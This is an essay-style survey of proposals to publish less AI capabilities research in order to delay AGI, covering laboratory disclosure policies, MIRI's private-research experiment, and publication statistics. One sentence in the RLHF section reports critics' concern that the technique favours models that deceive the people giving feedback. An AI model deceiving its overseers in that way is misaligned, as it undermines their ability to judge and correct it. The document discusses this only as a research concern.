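# Publishing less AI capabilities research as a way to buy time before AGI

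## What a publication slowdown is and what "buying time" means

Under a proposed publication slowdown, AI laboratories and universities would release less of the research that makes AI systems stronger, or release it later. Supporters fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. They hope that spreading research more slowly will delay AGI or give careful developers more time to work. They usually call this "buying time".

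Suppose a laboratory's researchers find a method that cuts the cost of training a model by a third. A training run that took 90 days now takes 60, or the laboratory can train for the full 90 days and get a model that would previously have needed 50% more chips. If the researchers publish the method, any rival that can reproduce it gets the same saving, and so do university groups with few chips, some of which study safety. If they don't publish, only the laboratory gets the saving until somebody else finds the method or an employee takes it to a new job. Should the laboratory publish, and should it be the one to decide?

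### How results travel

AI researchers mostly publish by posting preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, and by presenting at conferences. Many also release their code, and companies describe results in blog posts. A paper can greatly help competitors. Reed Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, gives the example of Google's "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper's wide circulation sped up other developers' work, including OpenAI's work on GPT.

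Much knowledge also spreads without being published. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They can reuse efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, or train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). Spies also steal secrets, people share ideas at house parties in San Francisco, and staff take what they know to new employers. If a laboratory announced only that training now costs a third less, as in the example above, rivals would know that there was something to look for.

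Some other researchers would then find the withheld result independently. This rediscovery limits how much time withholding can buy, and its speed is hard to guess. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, says that deep learning has a long history of people missing simple insights for years. A simple insight might therefore stay undiscovered for a long time, but it could also leak easily, because one engineer can explain it to another in casual conversation.

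Publishing a paper differs from releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run that model immediately, without paying to train it. A paper's readers still need chips, data and engineers to use its method, but they can apply it to later models, including ones stronger than any its inventors have built. Weights lose their value as newer models overtake them, whereas a good method may save money for years. The dispute over open weights is therefore separate from the one over publishing research, although people often conflate them.

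### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is research that mainly enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. The cost-cutting method is a clear example. Safety research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, or to detect and limit harm from them. A slowdown would apply to capabilities research but not to safety research, because safety methods help most when they spread. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, relies on this spread in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once a developer has published them.

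Some safety research, however, also raises capabilities. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns from these marks to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers took up the technique because it can teach a system what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A 2022 post, *Ways to buy time*, lists it among the proposals for making AI safe that AGI researchers expect to work, and also mentions critics who think it favours models that deceive the people giving the feedback. RLHF also helped turn language models, which merely continue a text, into chatbots that people wanted to use. In an account for OpenAI, Pachocki similarly describes fine-tuning and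 reinforcement learning as drawing out the latent abilities that a model gains from training on a huge body of text.

Whether a method like RLHF counts as safety or capabilities research depends on whether one classifies it by aim or by effect. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, reproduces a 2016 definition based on aim, in which safety research is work directed primarily at reducing risks rather than at improving capabilities. RLHF clearly fits that definition. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Thomas Larsen and Dean (2026) classify by effect. They propose to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, and they include any work that raises capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, so RLHF would fall under the cap. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but think the exact wording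 matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from work not labeled as capabilities research. Their strict rule seems right for computing time, but applied to papers it would classify a great deal of useful safety work as capabilities research.

It also matters who decides what counts as capabilities research. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a trial rule for models that advance the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence). For 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it for research on making the next generation more capable, though safety and security work may continue, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work falls into each category. A laboratory that classified its own papers would face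 the same objection.

### Degrees of restraint

Full openness was never quite the norm. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that researchers already choose how to release each result and which audiences to share it with, often for practical or commercial reasons. A slowdown would change how much they withhold and why.

The mildest step is an embargo, a delay between finishing a paper and releasing it. Google adopted something close to one in 2023. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Google's researchers could release AI papers only after the company had a chance to build the findings into its products.

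The next option is to publish but leave out the key details. The laboratory in the example could report its one-third saving, with graphs, and keep the method secret. Pachocki's post for OpenAI does this by giving figures for how well successive models predict text without explaining how to train them. He writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because they show competitors where it stands, but did so because the industry urgently needs shared safety standards.

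A laboratory can go further and share the paper only with selected parties. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of sharing research with a predetermined circle of people and organisations that meet certain conditions, such as good information security. For instance, a laboratory might share the cost-cutting paper with a government institute but not with the public.

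A further step is to publish nothing at all. *Ways to buy time* cites Anthropic's commitment not to publish capabilities work beyond the state of the art, and the internal policy of Conjecture, a smaller AI company, on information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. Researchers who don't publish lose credit for their discoveries. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a journal that would address this by verifying a result, announcing only that the paper exists, and keeping a record of who came first until it is safe to release the rest. She writes that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s so that nuclear research would not help Germany.

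The last step is for the state to make disclosure an offence, as American law does for the design of nuclear weapons. Every milder step depends on the consent of a researcher, an employer or a journal, but a law can bind people who disagree with it, though only within its jurisdiction.

How strict a slowdown is and how many papers it covers are separate questions. A general publication slowdown, or blanket slowdown, reduces or delays capabilities papers as a class, without judging each one individually. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) listed a "reduced pace of publication" as a possible measure in a report on publication norms. It argued that slower publishing would leave time to assess risks and digest results, and might discourage authors from resubmitting a rejected paper with quick, minor tweaks. These reasons had little to do with AGI.

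Case-by-case review means deciding for each result whether, when, in what detail and to whom to release it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested assessing risks before publishing research in areas of special concern, such as digital security. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine learning researchers, found that researchers more familiar with AI safety were more likely to support review before publication.

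A reviewer checking for misuse would probably let the cost-cutting paper through, since it doesn't teach anyone how to attack anything, but a blanket rule would hold it back simply because it makes AI stronger. Reviewers could also ask how much each paper speeds up the whole field, but that is much harder to judge than whether a criminal could use it.

A lab-specific intervention targets what one or a few developers do, through a pause in training, an outside evaluator or a legal duty, without restricting publication. One example is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Another is the set of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. According to Mynavi News, they cover risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods and safety standards,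 and none of them restricts publication.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* observed in 2018 that when AI researchers withheld results, they usually did so to protect intellectual property. Commercial secrecy can slow the spread of methods as effectively as any safety policy, because a rival goes without the one-third saving whatever the reason for withholding it. But commercial secrecy won't necessarily hide the same papers, or hide them for as long.

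### Computing power and algorithmic progress

Developers get more capable systems by using more computing power, or by using it better. The second is algorithmic progress: improvement in methods that lets them reach a given capability with less computing power. A rough formula is

effective computing power = physical computing power × efficiency of the methods.

A method that cuts the computing power needed for training by a third multiplies the efficiency term by 1.5. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists this as a weakness of rules based on the amount of computing power used in a training run, because better algorithms gradually reduce how much training requires. Publishing less has the opposite limitation. It directly affects only efficiency, so laboratories could keep buying chips even if they all stopped publishing.

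Better methods and computing power aren't completely separate. Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that yield better methods, and a method that makes chips more productive makes them more attractive to buy. Larsen and Dean argue that any proposal that slows AI must either reduce an input (computing power for training, computing power for experiments, or human or automated labour) or make developers use those inputs less efficiently. Withholding a paper makes everyone outside the laboratory less efficient, because they must use staff time and run experiments to find what the laboratory already knows.

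How much a publication slowdown could matter depends on how much of today's progress comes from methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, who was giving a personal opinion and believes that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from efficiency gains. Even if that is correct, many of those gains now arise inside companies that publish little about their best models, and a new norm would make no difference to papers they were not going to release anyway.

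### Three meanings of time

*Ways to buy time* urged more safety researchers to work on delaying AGI instead of on technical problems, and listed publication policies as one way to do so. The phrase has since spread beyond safety researchers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower capabilities progress so that risk prevention can keep up. But "time" can mean a later date for AGI, more months with nearly dangerous systems available, or a longer lead for a careful developer, and a policy that gains one kind of time may reduce another.

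In the simplest sense, buying time means that AGI arrives later. This gives everyone longer to do research, train new safety researchers and pass laws, but much of that work will concern systems quite unlike the ones that eventually matter.

In his series *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman uses "crunch time" for the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models, when they already have nearly dangerous systems. He thinks a month then is roughly worth more than a month now. There will be more safety researchers, with stronger models to help them and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones look like, and governments will be attentive. Developers can also do the extra work of making a particular model safe, the "alignment tax", only once that model exists. On the other hand, the world may be changing faster, and many more people will be competing for influence. He concedes that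 the exact difference in value is unclear, even for particular goals. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small attempt to add time during this period. It gives human researchers two weeks to study a new model before the model helps build its successor.

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A careful developer with a long lead can stop to fix a problem without losing first place. Leads are currently short. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. *Slowing AI* calls this burning a lead, and a laboratory that does it now won't have that lead later, when a pause might be more useful.

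Publishing less would widen the lead of the top laboratories, because slowing the spread of ideas mostly hurts the laboratories behind them. Other ways of slowing AI affect leads differently. In Stein-Perlman's example, a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would hold back the leading laboratories while the rest caught up. More expensive computing power would slow everyone about equally. Grace likewise lists releasing less helpful research as a way for laboratories to slow other laboratories.

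A leading laboratory that stops publishing may lengthen its lead without delaying AGI much, which is a problem for anyone who mainly wants AGI to come later. Stein-Perlman holds that slowing AI comes down to slowing the leading laboratories, but a laboratory that hides a cost-cutting method can still use it. Withholding it delays AGI only to the extent that the other leaders, or the university researchers they all draw on, would have used the paper. A longer lead helps if the leading developer is careful, but a reckless developer would also lengthen its lead by not publishing. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell careful developers from reckless ones. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that open research gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, which they need to hold the laboratories to account.

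A slowdown can also create an overhang, which is unused computing power or ideas that build up during the slowdown and allow faster progress once it ends. If a law froze the size of training runs for two years while factories kept making chips, developers could leap ahead when it lapsed. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust. A steady one-year embargo on papers would not cause a leap, because after the first year papers would come out at the old rate, a year late. But if the embargo collapsed, a year's worth of methods would reach every laboratory at once, perhaps just when AI systems were becoming dangerous.

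Suppose a month of crunch time is as useful as two ordinary months. Suppose also that an embargo adds twelve ordinary months before it collapses, and that the burst of new methods afterward removes six months of crunch time. AGI would arrive six months later, but there would be no gain in useful time. If a month of crunch time were as useful as three ordinary months, the embargo would have done harm.

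## What AI laboratories publish and withhold now

AI laboratories already withhold a lot of capabilities research. OpenAI and Anthropic initially cited safety as their reason, while Google cited competition, but outsiders now find it hard to tell the motives apart.

### OpenAI, from its charter to GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The passage does not mention protecting a commercial advantage. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society. Doing leading capabilities research while publishing less of it probably does more to lengthen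 a laboratory's lead than to delay AGI.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It published a paper on how the model worked but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and released their own copy of the full model.

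OpenAI mainly withheld GPT-2's weights, along with the training code and data, though people often cite the model as a case of withheld research. Because the method was public, two graduates could reproduce the model within about six months. The episode gives some idea of how long it takes others to reproduce a model from a public method, but it is a poor guide to how long an unpublished method would stay secret.

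OpenAI published the size and design of GPT-3 in 2020, although it sold access to the model instead of releasing it. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, contains test scores and a long account of safety work but omits the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change.

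OpenAI still disclosed in the GPT-4 technical report that it had predicted part of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. Competitors could then be confident that such forecasts were possible, even if they had to work out most of the details themselves.

### Anthropic's rule and its two reasons

Anthropic decides what to publish by subject. Its March 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* said the company aims to publish safety research steadily but generally does not publish capabilities work, to avoid speeding up capabilities progress. Anthropic had also kept the first version of its chatbot, Claude, for safety research before offering it to the public. The company counts RLHF as safety research, so its policy permits papers on the technique even though it made chatbots far more useful.

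Less than a year later, Albergotti gave a different reason for the same practice. He reported that Anthropic remained committed to publishing all its safety research but withheld capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Around that time, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned lawmakers in Washington that without public computing power for universities, a very small group of companies would hold insights that are hard to publish.

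Anthropic could sincerely have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding research. If publishing became good business, for instance because a famous paper would attract recruits or investors, only a laboratory that was withholding the paper for safety would forgo the benefit. Until a laboratory visibly faces that choice, outsiders have little evidence of its motives besides its own statements.

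### Google's embargo

Google changed its publication policy for commercial reasons. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off sharing their work until the company had turned it into products. He had run his department like a university, and it had put out nearly 500 studies since 2019. Dean explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to the opening of a Washington Post report carried in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

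Two years later the Financial Times reported on stricter rules at Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its Google Brain team. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper that the laboratory had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces the start of the story, lists among the changes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

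Some of the withheld papers would not have helped competitors build anything. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini, Google's main family of models, look worse than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind sometimes blocked papers on the vulnerabilities of other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile.

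Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. ITdaily adds that the company acknowledged a change of policy. The stricter review therefore seems well established. The claim about unflattering results is weaker, because it rests on fewer people, all anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the papers. It is still plausible, since few companies want to publicize that a competitor's product is better.

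DeepMind's six-month embargo can matter a great deal because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate. A rival close behind DeepMind may have found its own solution before an embargoed paper appears, while a laboratory a year behind could still use the paper when it came out. The embargo therefore withholds the most help from DeepMind's closest competitors, as one would expect of a commercial rule.

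Critics outside the company worried about a much wider loss. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped biologists around the world. But the reported embargo covers strategic papers on generative AI, so a tool for biologists is not an obvious target. Her fear is more reasonable for discoveries with both scientific and commercial uses, such as a better way of training large models.

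The rules may also have led some staff to leave Google. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left directly because of this. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people in these roles for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

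But publication rules are probably not the main reason people left DeepMind. Current and former staff mentioned large pay offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Of the people who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its capabilities research freely. Another 21% went to Meta. These people took their knowledge of DeepMind's methods with them, presumably including some from papers still under embargo.

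Secrecy did not give Google a lasting lead either. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of the testing company Artificial Analysis, who says that Google briefly had the smartest model in the world, but that by August 2026 its strongest released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. That month Google replaced DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with a manager who reports directly to the head of Google. Some engineers saw this as a step toward absorbing the laboratory into the company, though Google said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. If the engineers are right, DeepMind is unlikely to return to freer publication soon.

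### What companies disclose about their models

In early 2024 Albergotti called Meta the lone outlier among the large companies because it still made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama models. Meta looked much less exceptional by December 2025, when researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third Foundation Model Transparency Index. They gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models, on topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

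These falls are hard to interpret. The researchers changed their criteria for the first time, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half and so probably lowered the average. But some changes in disclosure don't depend on the scoring. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

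Scores also vary widely between companies. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023, but in 2025 they were the bottom two of the six companies scored every year. The researchers conclude that a company's transparency depends mainly on its own priorities. If they are right, a change of leadership or strategy can undo years of openness, as it may have done at Meta, and could presumably undo a policy of restraint as easily.

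The index is only an indirect measure of a publication slowdown. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as energy and water use. Withholding this information may be bad for the public, but it does little to stop a rival from building a stronger model. Secrecy about training data and computing power matters more, because those details help a competitor judge how a developer got its results.

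A company can also score badly while publishing important methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, explained in a January 2025 paper how it used reinforcement learning to train R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and it also released the weights. Yet it scored in the bottom half of the index, and Stanford's researchers describe DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta as quite opaque even though all three release model weights. To find out whether Chinese laboratories were slowing the spread of capabilities research, one would have to look at their papers rather than their transparency scores.

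### Counting papers

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of papers with at least one industry author at five leading AI conferences had declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The study covered 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 and used a language model to identify authors' affiliations from the text of each paper. In a manual check of 160 papers, the model had classified the affiliations correctly about 96% of the time.

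Industry's share of papers can fall even as its number of papers grows. The conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the industry share would have had to fall by more than 45% for the number of industry papers to fall. If companies contributed to 30% of the papers in 2021 and 20% in 2024, their total would have risen from about 1,980 to about 2,400. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number of industry papers has declined, but the chart they rely on shows percentages.

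An older dataset shows a similar reversal. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten conferences and counted those whose acknowledgments mention company funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds, because the method misses papers by company researchers that don't acknowledge their employer's funding. Gnewuch and Ruas caution that the decline need not mean industry is doing less AI research, since companies may be publishing in preprints and on their own websites instead.

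The timing also makes it unlikely that commercial secrecy started the decline in industry's share, though secrecy may have deepened it later. In both datasets, the share peaked before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and before Dean told Google's researchers to hold off publishing. Faster growth in university research could cause the same decline even if no company had changed its publication rules.

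The research that companies still publish has become easier to reuse. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and that since 2018 industry papers have documented their experiments more fully than academic ones on most of the measures compared. They suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work, or work whose code no longer gives a company an edge. If so, companies are documenting their commercially harmless research thoroughly and withholding the valuable research, which makes conferences look more open while the most advanced laboratories become more closed.

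Counts of conference papers are a poor guide to how much some companies make public. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, mostly publish through their own channels.

Paper counts also give a minor result the same weight as the transformer paper, so a company could double its count while withholding the method its rivals most want. In Albergotti's article, Daniel Zhang of Stanford says that big technology companies still publish many AI papers, but that these are less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

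### Commercial secrecy and deliberate restraint

AI laboratories have only partly cut back on publishing, and mostly for commercial reasons, so they decide what to withhold differently than safety advocates would. A company considers whether a paper would help its competitors or hurt its reputation, while an advocate of slower progress considers whether it would make AI systems more capable. The table applies both tests to four kinds of paper.

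| Paper | A company protecting its position | An advocate of slower capabilities progress |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train large models | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| Tests in which the company's own model does badly | Withholds them | Publishes them |
| A security flaw in a rival's model | May withhold it to avoid a quarrel | Warns the rival, then publishes |
| A capabilities method with no use in its products | Publishes it to attract recruits | Withholds it |

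They agree only on the first paper. If the former DeepMind researchers are right, commercial review has also suppressed papers of the second and third kinds, which help outsiders see what can go wrong with AI systems. A government concerned about safety might lose the papers it most needs if it simply encouraged companies to be more secretive.

When commercial secrecy does cover papers that would speed progress toward AGI, though, it has the same immediate effect whatever its motive. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applauds DeepMind for avoiding hype and, its author suspects, for not publishing some of its research. The author calls this prosocial and thinks it probably hurts DeepMind's own position in the race. Dean, by contrast, argued to his staff that Google had hurt itself by publishing. If Dean was right, DeepMind deserves less credit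 for its restraint, but its rivals still go without the unpublished research.

The motive for withholding research matters more over time. A company that withholds a method for profit has a strong incentive to use it fully, and to publish it once it stops being valuable, even if that happens at a dangerous time. It may also share the method with a paying partner. A laboratory that wanted to delay AGI would have to consider using the method less, which a commercial policy never requires.

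### Why faster progress does not prove that withholding fails

Progress at the frontier sped up over the same years in which the leading laboratories became more secretive. Laboratories also spent far more on chips in those years, and more computing power can hide the effect of methods spreading more slowly, so the faster progress does not show that withholding papers makes no difference.

AI progress can speed up as laboratories publish less, even if the secrecy is slowing it down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that while laboratories published openly, physical computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of methods threefold. Effective computing power, the product of the two, then grew 7.5-fold a year. Later, investment took off and laboratories stopped publishing. Physical computing power now grew fourfold a year, but efficiency only 2.5-fold, because researchers spent time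 on problems that others had already solved. Effective computing power grew tenfold a year, faster than before, but without the secrecy it would have grown twelvefold. The total growth rate alone would not reveal this slowdown.

Growing secrecy and faster progress probably also share a cause. ChatGPT showed that language models could make a lot of money, which attracted investment and gave companies a reason to guard their methods. Dean's announcement came three months after ChatGPT's launch. Secrecy would then increase in the years when progress was fastest, whether or not it affected progress.

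Withholding research may also take a long time to have an effect. When OpenAI stopped describing its models in 2023, its rivals could keep building for years on the transformer and the many other methods that companies had published in the previous decade, while DeepSeek and others went on publishing new ones. Two or three years of partial secrecy at some laboratories is therefore a weak test of what a general publication slowdown would do.

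People measure frontier progress by the best available model, but secrecy mostly slows the laboratories behind the leaders. Its effect would therefore show up first as a wider gap between leaders and followers. If the gap stayed the same, it would be hard to tell whether the withheld papers were useless or followers had found other ways to get the same ideas, such as hiring the leaders' staff.

None of this is evidence that withholding has bought much time. Secrecy may have had almost no effect, in which case efficiency in the example would have grown 2.5-fold a year without it. The totals cannot show whether secrecy slowed progress. That would require measuring how long other laboratories took to obtain individual methods that their inventors withheld.

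## The case for publishing less across the board

Supporters of a general publication slowdown don't wait for anyone to measure how long a withheld method stays secret. They argue that researchers usually can't tell how much harm a capabilities paper will do, and so should stay silent by default. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Capabilities ideas add up across groups, so a method that achieves little alone may achieve a lot in combination with other people's methods.
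2. A published idea reaches the least careful developer as soon as it reaches the most careful one.
3. A researcher who withholds a paper can still release it next year, but a researcher who releases it can never take it back.
4. Authors are bad at judging the harm their own papers will do, partly because they gain from publishing.
5. Researchers should therefore withhold capabilities papers by default instead of trusting their own judgment of each one.

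Suppose three laboratories each find a different way to cut the cost of training by a third, and the three methods work together. If all three publish, everyone can train for about 30% of the original cost (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). If none publishes, each laboratory still pays about 67%. Each team could truthfully say that its own paper saves only a third, even though the three papers together save about 70%.

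### How much research to withhold

Supporters disagree about which research is dangerous. In *Request*, safety researcher Nate Soares asks people to stop advancing the frontier of AI capabilities directly and for its own sake, but he exempts those who advance it as a regrettable side effect of safety research. Stopping the work goes further than withholding papers, but he asks it of fewer people. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* calls this position "capabilities withdrawal" and also attributes it to Zvi Mowshowitz and Connor Leahy. It distinguishes this from "alignment withdrawal", in which people hold back safety research too, in case it brings AGI closer.

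Tamsin Leake takes the second position in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers share their work. Unlike Anthropic, she would withhold much safety research too. She thinks almost any idea about AI could be dangerous to spread, and that only trusted safety researchers should discuss such ideas, in private.

Leake expects general insights into how AI works to help capabilities research more than safety research. She argues that building a superintelligence that does what people want is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. A safe design, she adds, is also only a few mistakes away from an unsafe one. Her example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which she thinks OpenAI would use to build stronger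 systems sooner. In her view, researchers should ask whether a result helps safety more than it helps capabilities, and withhold it if it doesn't, however small the effect.

She gives the same answer to people who want to discuss ideas that are already public. If an idea has spread 85% of the way, she would rather not push it to 87%. She concedes that safety researchers have no good private channel for sharing their work. She suggests that they keep their ideas to themselves or, if that is too hard, stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game.

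In the discussion below the post, Leake took a more moderate position, closer to a strong presumption against publishing than to a ban. She said she mainly wanted people to think before publishing, because many publish out of habit. She also thought it was generally good to publish research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to research on how to make it adopt them.

### MIRI's experiment with silence

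The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried keeping its own research private by default. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), by Soares, then its executive director, announced that most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet".

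MIRI's researchers worked on what they called deconfusion, which means making basic questions about AI precise enough to answer. For instance, they developed a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares gave two analogies for what such work might lead to. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread an insight like that widely. Probability theory was central to the discovery of methods that can recognize a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this by itself. An insight of that kind might help people build dangerous systems.

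MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, and Soares thought the consequences might take five or ten years to appear, so he wanted long delays before release. This uncertainty is a better reason to withhold research by default than the claim that authors are biased, because even an unbiased author can't foresee what other people will do with an idea ten years later.

Soares also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers shied away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and consider its dangers later. The only evidence is the staff's own reports, but the effect is plausible, and it means secrecy could speed up safety research, at least for people inside the organization.

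He expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its ideas. He still predicted a significant net speed-up.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project tried to find new foundations for building safe AI that did not depend on today's machine learning. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory. He did not list secrecy as a cause, though a lack of outside criticism could have contributed to poor execution or a flawed theory.

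The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, since hard research often fails in public too, and the project began in 2017, before MIRI announced the policy. But it counts against the hope that closed work would be fast enough to make up for its drawbacks, since MIRI lost hope in the project partly because it was moving too slowly. Withholding this research is also unlikely to have delayed AGI much, because ideas that led nowhere for MIRI would probably not have helped a company either. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute has since put policy and communications ahead of research, and wants governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

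### Why safety research may need more years, not more people

The case for slowing capabilities research is much stronger if safety research has to happen in sequence. A laboratory with enough staff and chips can test a hundred variants of a training method at once, but extra staff help much less when each step depends on the one before. MIRI expected its research to be sequential, because some confusions clear up only after researchers have resolved earlier ones. Leake likewise holds that safety takes more sequential time than capabilities, because it is the harder problem.

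Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AGI safe takes five consecutive steps of two years each, and that hiring more researchers can't shorten any of them. Safety research will then take ten years. If laboratories publish their capabilities research, AGI arrives in nine years, a year before the safety research is finished. If they withhold it, AGI arrives in eleven years, a year after the safety research is finished.

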